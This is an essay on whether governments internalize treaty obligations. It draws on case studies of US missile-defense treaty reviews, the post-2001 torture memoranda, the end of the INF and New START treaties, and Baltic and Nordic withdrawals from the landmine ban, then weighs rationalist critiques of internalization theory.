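One completed review let the Navy continue a missile defense program but restricted how it could test the system. The program, called Navy Upper Tier, was a defense against shorter-range missiles, with an interceptor fast enough to raise questions under the ABM Treaty. Lang (2018), in *SMDC History*, an Army command's history series, recounts that in April 1995 the department reported to Congress that the treaty permitted the system because it could not counter strategic missiles. The department required that nobody test it "in an ABM mode", meaning roughly against a long-range missile. The United States and Russia were still negotiating where to draw the line between defenses against shorter-range missiles and defenses against strategic ones, so the department was applying its own interpretation of a disputed rule.

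### The Aegis radar tests of 2001

Six years later, President George W. Bush's administration wanted to be rid of the treaty. Its officials had planned a much larger missile defense program, and one of them said in a briefing that they had designed it "without the consideration of ABM compliance issues". International Information Programs, the State Department office that published the briefing, said the review group would then judge each test as it came up, so the lawyers were reviewing plans that engineers had drawn up without them.

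International Information Programs' *Wolfowitz Urges Support of Congress for Missile Defense* (2001) contains Deputy Secretary of Defense Paul Wolfowitz's July 17 testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee. He said the group now had to identify treaty problems within ten working days of receiving new plans. He also named three possible problems: a planned test site, operating two kinds of radar at the same time, and using Aegis, a ship-based radar system, in tests against long-range missiles. Aegis was an obvious candidate because the treaty banned testing sea-based components.

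The group gave Wolfowitz a preliminary assessment on July 30. The next day a Pentagon spokesman, Rear Admiral Craig Quigley, told reporters that the group at least questioned whether some proposed activities would comply, but he would not say which ones. According to International Information Programs' *Defense Department Report on Missile Testing, Iraq* (2001), he said the department could reschedule a test, scale it down, or conclude after further study that it was lawful. He added that if a test had to go ahead at a particular time, the State Department and the White House would join the discussion, because the whole country was party to the treaty, not just one part of the government.

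On October 25 Donald Rumsfeld, the secretary of defense, announced that the department had held back several activities. Aegis radars would not track the target or the interceptor in a missile defense test scheduled for October 24, or a space rocket scheduled for launch on November 14. A radar at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California would not track the October target either. Rumsfeld (2001), in *US Defense Secretary Statement on Missile Defence Tests*, called the treaty a relic of the Cold War, but said the United States would not violate it while it was in force. He said some lawyers could argue that the tests were unlawful, which he did not concede, and "we do not want to get into that debate".

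This looks like good evidence for internalization. Rumsfeld thought the treaty was harmful, but he still gave up tests that his own lawyers might have been able to defend. Congress had not forced him to. Senate Democrats had tried to bar tests that would violate the treaty unless Congress approved them, but Kile's *Ballistic missile defence and nuclear arms control* explains that they shelved their objections after the September 11 attacks. Rumsfeld gave up the tests the following month, when that pressure had largely gone.

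However, he gave up very little. Boese reported in *Pentagon Puts Off Missile Defense Testing, Citing ABM Treaty* that the Pentagon had already postponed the October test for technical reasons. The test and the rocket launch would still take place, but without the extra radars. A Pentagon report from that March had found the Aegis radar's range too short for defense against strategic missiles, and a spokesman said testers simply wanted to "see what the radar can do".

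The timing also suited the administration. Bush had met Vladimir Putin on October 21 and was to meet him again in mid-November. Boese thought the announcement was both a goodwill gesture and a warning that the treaty had become an obstacle. Rumsfeld himself called the conflict an impetus for the talks. When Bush announced the withdrawal on December 13, *Rumsfeld Says ABM Withdrawal Is Right Move* (2001) reported the secretary's view that it would free the testing program.

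It is also hard to say how much the review group contributed. The decision on record is Rumsfeld's, and Wolfowitz had named the Aegis problem two weeks before the group reported. When a reporter asked who had told Wolfowitz about it, Quigley didn't know. The case does show that the department tried to avoid a possible violation, even under leaders who disliked the rule. But the same procedure gave those leaders a list of tests that the treaty obstructed, which they could use to argue for leaving it.

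### The State Department's lawyers

Foreign-ministry lawyers often become involved before there is a treaty to comply with. Koh, who was the State Department's legal adviser under Barack Obama, describes the Circular 175 procedure in *Twenty-First-Century International Lawmaking* (2012). Under this procedure, named after a 1955 department circular, an agency that wants to conclude an international agreement must first submit it to the State Department for legal and policy review, even if the agency will do the negotiating. The lawyers check that the government has the authority to make the agreement. They also check that every agency involved understands what the agreement would require, so that they can judge whether the United States will be able to comply.

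Koh said that his time in office had made him more confident that standard procedures produce habitual compliance, but he was defending both his office and his theory. He cited a less favorable view of the procedure from the law professor Oona Hathaway, who had argued in 2008 that Circular 175 gives officials relatively little guidance on whether to use a treaty or an executive agreement that Congress has authorized. Both claims can be true, because a review can be exhaustive and still leave the reviewers a lot of discretion.

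Early review also affects how we should read a country's compliance record. Koh told European colleagues that the United States joins agreements slowly because it takes them seriously. *An American International Law?* (Koh 2011) contrasts an American habit of complying before ratifying with other countries' habit of ratifying before complying. If lawyers filter out commitments the government would find hard to keep, its record will look good partly because it avoided the hard cases, much as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would expect. Filtering is still useful because it prevents careless promises, but it doesn't show that lawyers can hold a government to a promise it regrets.

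Koh's 2011 lecture also lists four roles of the legal adviser: counselor to the department, the country's conscience on international law, defender of its interests before courts and tribunals, and its public spokesperson on legal matters. The same person may therefore have to tell colleagues in private that a policy is unlawful and then defend it in public. An adviser who expects to defend a policy publicly has a reason to object to it early, but also a reason to find an acceptable argument for it.

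### When the rule has to reach a police station

The State Department's lawyers have much less influence over officials who don't work for the federal government. The Vienna Convention on Consular Relations requires authorities to tell detained foreigners that they may contact their consulate. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled in the Avena case that the United States had violated this duty toward 51 Mexicans on death row in American states. It ordered the United States to review each conviction.

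Bush told the state courts in 2005 to give effect to the judgment. Texas refused, and in 2008 the Supreme Court held that a president acting alone could not enforce it in American courts, although Chief Justice John Roberts accepted that the judgment was an international obligation. In 2011 Koh signed a brief asking the Supreme Court to delay the execution of one of these men, Humberto Leal Garcia. The court refused by five votes to four. The secretaries of state and defense and the attorney general supported a bill to provide federal review, but Congress had not passed it when Koh spoke in October 2012.

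Two presidents and the government's main international lawyer had thus tried for years to obey a ruling, but the country had still not complied. The obstacle was that the officials who accepted the obligation did not control the courts that had to carry it out, rather than a hostile president or a clever reinterpretation. A state court could comply voluntarily, and in September 2012 Nevada's supreme court ordered a hearing on whether the lack of consular help had harmed one of the Mexican defendants.

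Koh thought that most violations of the consular rule happened because "street-level officials" had never heard of it. Since 1997 the State Department had published a free manual and held briefings for police, prisons, governors' offices and bar associations. He described this training as an application of his theory of internalization, but it fits Chayes and Chayes's managerial theory just as well. To find out whether the training worked, a researcher would have to check how often police now tell detained foreigners about their consular rights. If police do so without being reminded, that would be fairly strong evidence that the rule was becoming routine.

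### Why it matters who asks the lawyers, and when

Government lawyers don't interpret every treaty continuously. Ingber (2013), in *Interpretation Catalysts and Executive Branch Legal Decisionmaking*, examines the events that make the American government decide what it thinks the law requires. Such an event can force it to take a position on a new question, or can reopen an old one. Ingber argues that each kind of event leads to a different decision process, with its own pressures and biases.

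The cases above fit her argument. Lawyers see a test plan before anyone has acted on it, so they can suggest moving a radar or changing a date without accusing a colleague of a breach. In a lawsuit, the government's lawyers usually have to defend something it has already done, so they presumably prefer an interpretation that makes it lawful. Officials reporting to an international body have a different incentive, because they want the country to look law-abiding. When American officials presented their human rights record in Geneva in 2011, other governments responded with 228 recommendations, by Koh's count.

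What prompts a legal question also helps determine which office gets it. Officials who want permission can ask early, choose a sympathetic lawyer and describe the problem in terms that favor their plan, while officials who want to stop a policy may have to wait until it becomes public. Predictions about how a government will interpret a treaty should therefore account for who raised the issue as well as what the treaty says.

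### Lawyers who give permission

A legal office can make an action easier by approving it. Examples include Sofaer's broad reading of the ABM Treaty and Koh's defense of the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, which deals with enforcing intellectual property rights. Many law professors doubted that the president could join the trade agreement without specific approval from Congress. Koh's office concluded that he could. It relied on a 2008 statute that urged the executive to work with other countries on the subject, on the agreement's consistency with existing American law, and on similar agreements that earlier governments had made in the same way.

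That may well have been the right answer, and the dispute concerned the president's powers at home more than compliance with a treaty. But it shows that officials can use earlier opinions to turn past practice into authority for the next agreement, as well as to stop someone who wants to break with that practice.

In *International Law Constraints as Executive Power*, Ingber (2016) makes the broader argument that a body of law meant to restrain the executive can add to its power at home. The executive has wide discretion in interpreting international law, and the institutions meant to check it often know little about the subject. International law is also too weak to serve as the only check on the government. She illustrates the problem with Justice Department lawyers who had to decide, with no judge to review their answer, whether the government could lawfully kill an American citizen in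 Yemen. Intelligence officials told them that he posed a serious threat and that capturing him was impossible.

The lawyers also depended on other officials for the facts. If an intelligence agency says that capture is impossible, a lawyer can ask for evidence but can seldom investigate independently. A careful legal opinion may then do little more than restate the agency's assumptions in a formal document. Officials can rely on that document and tell critics that the lawyers approved.

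Governments can also replace the lawyers. Those in Ingber's example had taken charge of their office only a year earlier. A new president can appoint people with a different view of a treaty without amending the treaty or any statute. Procedures are only somewhat harder to change than people. The deputy secretary of defense approved the Pentagon's 2020 directive, and a successor could sign another one.

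### What makes a legal office hard to get around

The timing of a lawyer's objection seems to matter most. The Pentagon moved a radar out of a test with little trouble, while the attempt to repair the consular violations after the trials had gone on for eight years and was still unfinished when Koh described it. The two cases differ in many other ways, but it is plausible that an objection is easier to act on before a program starts, when officials can still change the design, than afterwards, when it threatens budgets, careers and sometimes a court judgment.

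Early involvement helps less if the lawyers depend on the people whose work they review. The Pentagon's review group is partly protected because its members come from several offices, so a program manager can't choose a friendly lawyer. But the members all answer to the secretary of defense. They have professional standing and the right to put a disagreement in writing, but a superior can still overrule them.

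A written record can have an effect long after its author has left, as the four-year-old legal opinion did in Koh's story of the Haitian boat. The Pentagon's requirement to record reasons and separate views could do the same if later officials can find the file. That is harder for secret programs, because the 2020 directive sends their treaty questions through a special channel before they reach the review group, and few people outside that channel will know what it decided.

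Ignoring the record is harder when there is an outside audience. In July 2001 Senator Carl Levin complained that only weeks earlier officials had told his committee to expect no treaty conflict in the coming year. Wolfowitz replied, "We are in a gray area, Mr. Chairman," International Information Programs reported. The senators could not read the review group's findings, but they knew the group existed and could ask what it had found. Leaks also create an audience, but they don't always come from a treaty's defenders or help them, as with Weinberger's letter before the Geneva summit.

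Resignation is the last resort of an official who has lost the argument, and it works only if someone listens. William Sims's resignation did not change Sofaer's interpretation of the ABM Treaty, but it gave the Senate a witness from inside Sofaer's office.

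## When do absorbed norms give way to security fears?

A dissenting memorandum or a resignation restrains a government only while enough people in power still accept the rule it defends. A serious threat strains that acceptance, because leaders may conclude that the rule endangers the country. This happened to the ban on torture in the United States after September 11, 2001. The ban should have held up well, because Americans had built it into treaties, criminal law and official policy.

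### The torture ban in American law

The United States helped draft the UN Convention against Torture and ratified it in 1994. Congress made it a federal crime to commit torture abroad while acting with official authority, punishable by up to twenty years in prison, or by death if the victim died. In 1996 it also made grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions federal crimes. In 1999 the government told the UN Committee against Torture that American law allowed no exception for emergencies or superior orders. Schmidt and Sikkink, in *Partners in Crime*, quote that statement as evidence that the country's commitments were clear before 2001.

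In practice, the U.S. Army's School of the Americas had used manuals that approved torture, and the Clinton administration had sent terrorism suspects to Egypt, where officials tortured and executed several of them. But senior U.S. officials did not defend torture in public, and the Pentagon dropped the manuals after critics found them.

When the Senate approved the convention, it insisted that torture meant an act "specifically intended" to cause severe pain, and Congress copied the phrase into the criminal statute. A lawyer could therefore narrow the ban by arguing about what "severe" and "specifically intended" meant.

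Lawyers in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions other agencies treat as binding, narrowed the definition of torture on August 1, 2002. In a memorandum signed by Jay Bybee, the head of the office, and drafted largely by John Yoo, they wrote that physical pain amounted to torture only if it matched the pain of serious injury, "such as organ failure, impairment of bodily function, or even death". They took this wording from a statute on emergency health benefits. They added that the president, as commander in chief, could override the criminal law. In a second memorandum that day, the office approved ten interrogation methods for use on the prisoner Abu Zubaydah, including waterboarding, which makes the victim feel that he is drowning.

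The CIA wanted these opinions because it feared prosecution. Schmidt and Sikkink argue that its efforts to protect itself show that many officials knew others would see their actions as crimes. The statute did affect the officials' behavior, but as a legal risk for lawyers to manage. In Koh's terms, they were trying to do the minimum needed to comply, and few appear to have been obeying.

### Resistance, exposure and repair

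Much of the resistance inside the government came from other lawyers. William Taft, the State Department's legal adviser, argued early in 2002 that the Geneva Conventions applied to the war in Afghanistan. FBI agents objected to the treatment of Abu Zubaydah, and their director kept them out of such interrogations. Alberto Mora, the Navy's general counsel, learned in December 2002 that Donald Rumsfeld had approved harsh interrogation methods at Guantanamo Bay. On January 15, 2003, Mora threatened to put his objections in a signed memorandum, and Rumsfeld suspended the approval that day. Senior military lawyers later objected in writing to a Pentagon study that adopted the Justice Department's reasoning. But none of them could overrule the Office of Legal Counsel, and few knew what the CIA was doing.

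The Senate Intelligence Committee published the summary of its investigation into CIA detention and interrogation in December 2014. It found that the CIA had held at least 119 prisoners in secret prisons abroad, had used "enhanced" interrogation methods on at least 39 of them, and had held at least 26 who did not meet the agency's own standard for detention. According to Human Rights Watch, the CIA made some prisoners with broken bones in their legs and feet stand for days without sleep.

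In the spring of 2004 the press published photographs of abuse at Abu Ghraib, an American military prison in Iraq, and the main 2002 memorandum leaked soon afterwards. Jack Goldsmith, who had since become head of the Office of Legal Counsel, withdrew it that June, and a replacement in December dropped the comparison with organ failure. Withdrawing the memorandum corrected the legal argument but did not end the practice. In May 2005 the office secretly concluded that the CIA's methods, including waterboarding, were lawful under the new reasoning too.

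Congress then passed the Detainee Treatment Act of 2005. It banned cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment of anyone in American custody anywhere, and limited military interrogators to the methods in the Army's field manual. It also gave officials who had relied on legal advice a defense against prosecution. The CIA stopped using coercive methods in November 2007. On January 22, 2009, President Obama ordered every agency to follow the Army manual, and in 2015 Congress wrote that restriction into law. The Defense Department still writes the manual, but the law bars the manual from including the use or threat of force.

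Donald Trump tested the restored ban on torture. As a candidate he promised methods "a hell of a lot worse than waterboarding", and in early 2017 a leaked draft order would have started a review of whether to reopen the CIA program. Schmidt and Sikkink (2019) reported in *Breaking the Ban* that he had not carried out this promise, largely because the military and the foreign policy establishment opposed it. The law was also clearer by then than in 2002. But this was an easier test than the one in 2002, because the country had not just suffered an attack on the scale of September 11.

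### Did the norm regress?

McKeown, in *Norm regress*, argued that key members of the Bush administration were norm revisionists who tried to reshape the ban on torture. He extended Finnemore and Sikkink's sequence with a stage in which an internalized norm loses its legitimacy. In his abstract, quoted in Duck of Minerva's *Death to Norms* (2012), he complained that constructivists had a "nice norm bias" and neglected such reversals. He thought further torture by liberal states might cause a crisis for the international ban as well.

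Opinion polls support the domestic part of his claim. Johnson, Mora and Schmidt (2016) cite a 2014 survey in which a majority of Americans considered the CIA's use of torture justified. The philosopher Christopher Kutz also relied on polls when he argued that the American norm was probably dead, according to *How Norms Die* (2014), a reply to him in *Ethics & International Affairs*. Kutz thought that before 2001 policymakers had ruled torture out without weighing it against other options. This is close to what internalization means, and when a presidential candidate wins votes by promising torture, that is fairly good evidence that internalization has weakened.

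Koh distinguishes legal, political and social internalization, and here they moved in different directions. The law against torture was stronger in 2015 than in 2001, while public rejection of torture was probably weaker. In Koh's cases, one kind of internalization usually helps another, but here Congress may have needed a stricter statute because it could no longer count on officials and voters to find torture unthinkable.

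The international part of McKeown's claim has less support. In the Duck of Minerva post, the political scientist Charli Carpenter objected that American apathy was weak evidence about a norm among states, and that McKeown lacked good evidence of how other governments had reacted. She also asked why a violation should damage the norm, when it might only damage the violator's moral authority.

Schmidt and Sikkink's 2019 article supplied much of the missing evidence. They agreed that support for the torture ban had weakened in the United States, but found mixed evidence elsewhere. More than 120 countries had joined the torture convention by 2000 and 162 by 2017, and none had left. They also searched 251,287 leaked American diplomatic cables, in which officials often spoke more candidly than in public. European governments had repeatedly objected to American treatment of prisoners, at first in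 private. Worry that prisoners might end up at Guantanamo delayed a Dutch troop deployment to Afghanistan by nearly two and a half years. Other governments used the American example as an excuse. Ministers in Comoros, for instance, defended "enhanced interrogation techniques" on men they accused of being mercenaries. But no government declared the ban dead, and China and Cuba criticized the United States for how it treated prisoners.

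Schmidt and Sikkink concluded that the norm was not dying, and that the expectation of enforcement had been essential to its survival. European officials feared liability in their own courts or before the European Court of Human Rights, which later ruled against five governments that had helped the CIA. An enforcement theorist could cite this as support. However, the officials mainly feared courts applying law their own countries had accepted, rather than retaliation by other states, so legal internalization helped make the threat believable.

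Much of the disagreement comes from how scholars measure a norm's strength. Lesch and Zimmermann (2025), in *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations*, observe that scholars judge it by the norm's legal standing, by compliance or by belief in the norm, and so often reach competing conclusions. Lesch has also shown that violations can lead to a clearer rule. After the UN Committee against Torture found Israel and the United States in breach, it issued a general comment stressing that the ban on torture allows no exceptions.

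### What happened in the countries that helped

In *Partners in Crime*, Schmidt and Sikkink tested whether the CIA program had made other governments more repressive by comparing 168 countries from 1992 to 2011. Forty governments had taken an active part, for example by seizing suspects, hosting a secret prison or torturing prisoners on the CIA's behalf. Thirteen others had only let CIA flights stop over, and Schmidt and Sikkink grouped them with the countries that had not taken part.

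In the three years before 2001, the active participants were similar on average to other countries in their human rights records, wealth, armed conflict and American military aid. The study then used a difference-in-differences model to test whether the participants' records changed more than other countries' records after they joined. The model accounted for lasting differences between countries, worldwide changes in each year and each country's record in the previous year. Further versions controlled for factors such as terrorist attacks, civil war and trade with the United States.

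They found no worsening in the global average, but the human rights records of authoritarian participants fell by about 0.29 points on a zero-to-eight scale that covers torture, disappearances, political imprisonment and state killings. The records of democratic participants fell by an estimated 0.13 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on authoritarian participants continued after Obama ended the program.

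The Gambia, for example, helped the CIA transfer two men in 2002. Four years later, after an alleged coup attempt, its government held at least 27 people incommunicado and tortured some of them. When an American official complained, the speaker of the national assembly mentioned Guantanamo and replied that "such things even happen in developed countries".

The finding is plausible but modest, and Schmidt and Sikkink acknowledged that their data could not prove causation. Governments that joined the program may have faced threats that would have made them more repressive anyway. The contrast between democracies and dictatorships is also less certain than their summary suggests, because the estimates of 0.29 and 0.13 are not clearly different given their margins of error. The contrast is sharper for disappearances, which became worse only among the authoritarian partners. If Schmidt and Sikkink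 are right, officials who work together can learn to break a norm through the same kind of contact that Koh expects to spread norms.

### The end of the INF Treaty

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles, both nuclear and conventional, with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet. Inspectors observed the destruction, visited bases at short notice and continuously monitored one missile plant in each country. The treaty provided for inspections only until 2001.

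In July 2014 the US State Department reported that Russia had tested a ground-launched cruise missile with a range forbidden by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. American officials later identified it as the 9M729 and said that Russia had deployed it. Russia denied the charge and said in January 2019 that the missile could fly only 480 kilometers. It also accused the United States of a breach, saying that launchers at an American missile defense site in Romania could fire cruise missiles. The United States withdrew from the treaty on August 2, 2019, and tested a ground-launched cruise missile sixteen days later.

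Russia then said it would not deploy such missiles unless the United States placed its own within range of Russia. NATO did not take this promise seriously because it held that Russia had already deployed the 9M729. On August 4, 2025, the Russian Foreign Ministry announced that Russia no longer considered itself bound by this moratorium, and blamed American deployments in Europe and Asia.

American officials had absorbed a duty to comply with the treaty while it was in force. The Pentagon began research on a new missile in 2017, which the treaty allowed, but did not fly one until the withdrawal had taken effect. As with the ABM Treaty, this sense of duty did not stop the United States from withdrawing. Besides Russian cheating, American officials had another reason to leave, which was that China had never joined and had built a large force of missiles in the banned range.

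In Russia, the internalization was mostly formal. The 1993 constitution made ratified treaties part of Russian law and gave them priority over ordinary statutes, but no Russian court or legislature was likely to investigate a secret missile program. Leading officials had also never fully accepted the bargain. In 2007 Vladimir Putin complained publicly that countries such as Iran, Pakistan and North Korea could have these missiles while Russia could not.

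The two governments had also stopped using the treaty's dispute commission, which did not meet between 2003 and 2016. This gap fits Brunnée and Toope's view that unused rules lose their force, but Russia's dissatisfaction with the treaty may have caused both the gap and the breach. Once the United States was convinced that Russia was cheating, staying in the treaty meant being the only side that complied.

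### Mines on Russia's borders

Five countries that had fully carried out the landmine ban have left it. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February 2026. All five had destroyed their stockpiles, including about a million mines in Finland. Their governments argued that Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 had changed their security situation. Russia has never joined the ban and has laid huge numbers of mines in Ukraine.

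The five governments left openly and legally. Their parliaments approved the decision, in Finland by 157 votes to 18, and the governments then gave the six months' notice that the treaty requires. Ukraine's position is legally weaker. Under the treaty, a country at war cannot complete a withdrawal until the fighting ends, so in July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty's operation, although the treaty does not provide for suspension.

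Finland and Poland had joined only in 2012, and Finland had held out for years because its army relied on mines. They may have followed their European peers without ever absorbing the norm, as Goodman and Jinks's idea of acculturation suggests. Late joining does not seem to explain the Baltic states' withdrawal, though, since they had joined between 2003 and 2005 and were the first to leave. Peers can apparently make it easier to leave a treaty as well as to join one. The defense ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states jointly recommended withdrawal in March 2025, which probably made it less embarrassing for each of them.

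Norway also borders Russia but stayed in the treaty. It was one of the ban's early champions, and diplomats agreed the treaty's text in Oslo in 1997. This suggests that a country's decision to stay or leave depends on its history with the norm as well as the threat it faces. But Norway is only one case, and its border with Russia is short and lies in the far north.

### New START runs out

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired on February 5, 2026. It had limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It could be extended only once, for up to five years, and the two governments had used that extension in 2021.

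The treaty's routines had stopped working long before then. The two sides paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing American support for Ukraine, but said Russia would keep to the numerical limits. The United States then stopped sharing most of its data. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump called it a good idea, but the treaty expired without a signed replacement.

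The treaty could expire without either government violating it or persuading anyone that limits were wrong. A treaty with an end date needs new political support to continue past that date, and habits built around it can't replace an agreement to renew it. If the two countries keep to the old limits without a treaty, that would be some evidence that they had absorbed them, though the cost of building more weapons would explain it too. Without inspections or data exchanges, outsiders would also find it hard to tell whether the countries were keeping to the limits.

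### Theories of erosion

In *Things We Lost in the Fire*, Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013) argue that a dispute's effect on a norm depends on what is disputed. In a dispute over application, the parties accept the norm but disagree about whether it covers a situation or what it requires there. Such disputes are normal and usually make the norm more specific. In a dispute over validity, some parties reject the obligation itself. If this continues, breaches spread and other states stop calling them breaches, so the norm decays. They found that arguments about application had strengthened the responsibility to protect, whereas the argument over the whaling ban had shifted to whether there should be a ban at all.

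Panke and Petersohn give more weight to power and circumstances. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann summarize their 2012 article as arguing that norms erode when violations go unpunished. In *Norm challenges and norm death* (2016), Panke and Petersohn ask why some successful challenges abolish a norm while others only narrow it. A challenge succeeds only if the challengers are stronger than the norm's defenders. When they are, a precise norm in a changing environment tends to die, because nobody can reinterpret it to fit the new conditions. A vague norm in a stable environment tends to survive with a smaller scope.

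Schmidt and Sikkink call American torture policy "covert validity contestation". They think it misleadingly looked like a dispute over application because officials always claimed that they did not torture. The secret memoranda let the president authorize torture in an emergency, and the ban's central feature is that it makes no exception for emergencies. Their classification is reasonable, but it exposes a difficulty in the theory. A claimed exception is a dispute over application if the norm is "do not torture" and a dispute over validity if the norm is "never torture, whatever the reason". A researcher who chooses the description after seeing the outcome can make the case fit either prediction.

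The INF Treaty fits both theories fairly well. The dispute began over the factual question of one missile's range, while both governments increasingly doubted that a ban binding only two countries made sense. Panke and Petersohn would expect the norm to disappear because the range limits were exact and the military environment had changed. But their comparison of challengers with defenders adds little when there are only two parties and either can end the treaty by leaving.

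The landmine treaty's precision seems to explain why Finland left instead of asking for an exception. The treaty bans anti-personnel mines completely and permits no reservations, so Finland could not honestly have read it as allowing mines on its eastern border. The dispute was about whether the ban itself was valid, at least for countries next to Russia. But about 160 states remain members, and five departures do not make the challengers the stronger side. New START fits neither theory, because its limits lapsed without a serious argument about whether they were right.

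Percy and Sandholtz (2022), in *Why norms rarely die*, reject the idea of norm death. They argue that norms belong to larger structures of rules and can survive long periods of violation, and that apparent deaths are usually modification, replacement or obsolescence. Torture is one of their cases. Their argument is a useful warning against declaring a norm dead after a few years of violations. But they count a norm as dead only when it no longer exists in any form, so a ban could survive by their standard while protecting hardly anyone.

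### What made the difference

| | Torture ban | INF Treaty | Landmine ban | New START |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How governments departed from it | Secretly, while claiming to comply | Russia secretly, by the American account; the United States openly | Openly, by parliamentary vote | Partly suspended, then allowed to lapse |
| Need for others to keep it | Low | Very high | Moderate | Very high |
| Support in domestic law | Criminal statutes | No separate American ban; formal status in Russia | National law, which parliaments could change | No separate limits in either country |
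| Effect of one defector | Others can still keep the ban | It ends the bargain | Others can stay, but neighbors may leave | It ends the bargain |

Secrecy made the first violations easier, but it also left the American government open to exposure. Because the Bush administration kept claiming to respect the torture ban, the photographs and the leaked memorandum embarrassed it and let critics demand that it keep its word. Exposure works less well when the facts are technical. The United States could not publish all its evidence about the 9M729 missile without revealing how it had obtained it, so Russia could keep denying the charge. Exposure could not be used against the governments that left the landmine ban, because they had no hidden violation to reveal.

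Reciprocity probably explains most of the difference between torture and the missile treaties. A government that refuses to torture gives up a method that may not work, and its refusal does not become more dangerous when another state tortures. A government that gives up a class of missiles while its rival keeps them may be less safe. The landmine ban falls in between. Russia's neighbors joined without Russia when they thought an invasion unlikely, but the ban became hard to defend at home once they thought an invasion likely.

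Domestic statutes helped when one branch of government wanted to depart from the rule and another did not. An American president can leave a treaty on his own, as George W. Bush did with the ABM Treaty, but he can't repeal the torture statutes. A company can abandon a voluntary AI safety pledge even more easily than a president can leave a treaty. Statutes helped much less when the legislature shared the security fear. The parliaments that left the landmine ban also had the votes to rewrite the laws that had put it into effect.

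## Is internalization only self-interest under another name?

Finland stayed in the landmine ban treaty while it felt safe and left once it feared an invasion. A rationalist would say self-interest entirely explains both decisions, because states keep rules as long as they benefit from doing so. On this view, legal reviews, standard procedures and talk of obligation accompany a state's calculation of its interests but don't change the result.

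The best-known version of this argument comes from two American law professors, Eric Posner and Jack Goldsmith. They set it out in *A Theory of Customary International Law* (1999) and extended it to treaties in a book, *The Limits of International Law* (2005). They assumed that states pursue only their own interests, and identified four situations in which such states would behave as if they were following a rule. The examples below are simplified.

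| Model | Why the states behave alike | Example | What would end the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coincidence of interest | Each does what it would do anyway | Neither navy seizes the other's fishing boats, because they aren't worth the trouble | The boats become worth seizing |
| Coordination | Each wants to do whatever the other does | Ships from both countries pass each other on the same side | Both switch to another convention |
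| Cooperation | Each could gain by cheating, but the other would retaliate | Each navy spares valuable boats so that its own stay safe | One side stops caring about future dealings |
| Coercion | A strong state threatens a weak one | The weak navy spares the strong state's boats and gets nothing in return | The balance of power shifts |

The fishing boat example comes from a 1900 case in which the US Supreme Court held that international custom protected coastal fishing boats from capture in war, and ruled against the seizure of two boats off Cuba. Goldsmith and Posner thought the court had misread the history. In their view, navies had usually spared such boats because the boats had little military value, and had seized them when they had a reason to. They reached similar conclusions about neutrality, diplomatic immunity and maritime jurisdiction. They argued that most of the supposed customary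 rules arose because states' interests happened to coincide, and that coercion or repeated dealings between pairs of states explained the rest.

The self-interest argument is attractive because it explains breaches and compliance with the same few causes. It also explains why a government may keep one rule for a century and drop another within a year. An internalization theorist has to add that the first rule was internalized and the second was not, and often learns this only by seeing which rule the government kept.

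But the argument can't show that internalization doesn't happen, because Goldsmith and Posner excluded it at the start. Guzman (2006) pointed out in *Reputation and International Law* that they assumed states have no preference for obeying the law, do not care whether a rule is legitimate and have not absorbed a norm of compliance. Guzman, himself a rationalist, thought these assumptions reasonable because no other coherent model produced predictions. That is a fair reason to build a model this way, but such a model can only show that self-interest could have produced a pattern, not that it did.

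### Easy treaties and good reputations

Good compliance figures are also weak evidence for Koh's theory, because governments choose which treaties to sign. Downs and colleagues compared the problem to judging school orchestras. Suppose a school board member counts the mistakes at concerts in her district, which cut rehearsals, and in a district that didn't, and finds few in either. She can't conclude that rehearsals don't matter, because the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have started playing easier music, such as Haydn instead of Mahler. Governments likewise avoid negotiating treaties that they expect to break.

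To allow for this, researchers need to measure difficulty. Downs and colleagues used depth, which is how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe what a state would have done, so they suggested estimating it from the state's policy when it signed or from the earlier trend. They admitted that both estimates are crude.

A treaty's depth is harder to interpret if Koh is right. Suppose that ten years of legal argument convince a government that it no longer wants a certain weapon, and it then signs a treaty banning it. The treaty will look shallow because the government had already given up the weapon, even though the argument over the rule may have produced that change. A shallow treaty can therefore mean either that governments never gave anything up or that they had absorbed the rule before they signed.

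Guzman keeps Goldsmith and Posner's assumptions but gives international law a larger role. *How International Law Works* (2008) relies on three mechanisms. Under reciprocity, other states respond to a breach by withdrawing their own cooperation. Under retaliation, they impose a punishment that may also harm them. The third mechanism is reputation. A state that breaks its promises gets worse terms in later negotiations because others trust it less.

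Reputation is the most developed of the three. In Guzman's 2006 model, governments watch how a state behaves when a treaty conflicts with its other interests. They learn nothing if Iceland and Lesotho promise not to invade each other and keep their word. They also learn little if a government fails to send out environmental inspectors during a civil war.

Other governments learn more about a state from a treaty that is moderately burdensome to keep. They expect a state with a good reputation to comply, so it loses standing if it doesn't. If a state has a bad reputation, they expect it to break the treaty, so it gains standing by complying and loses none by breaking it. A state that expects to make many more agreements has more reason to protect its reputation. Guzman also allowed that a state may have separate reputations in different areas, such as a good one on trade and a poor one on the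 environment.

Guzman argued that reputation, like any other influence, works at the margin and changes a state's decision only when the other considerations are fairly close. This was his reply to the common objection that reputation can't matter because states often ignore it. His theory is weaker on human rights. A government that mistreats its own citizens may still be a reliable trading partner, so it is unclear why other states would trust it less in unrelated deals. *Rational Choice, Reputation, and Human Rights Treaties*, a review of Guzman's book, concludes that explaining why states join such treaties requires a broader idea of reputation than rational choice allows.

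### Posner's question about habit

When Obama nominated Koh as legal adviser in 2009, Eric Posner complained that Koh had never explained how officials become so used to following international law that they do so even when a breach would serve the state better. His complaint is too strong where organizations are concerned, since Koh did describe how ministries build rules into their procedures. But these procedures better explain how an organization repeats a decision than why its members would defend the rule when their superiors want to drop it.

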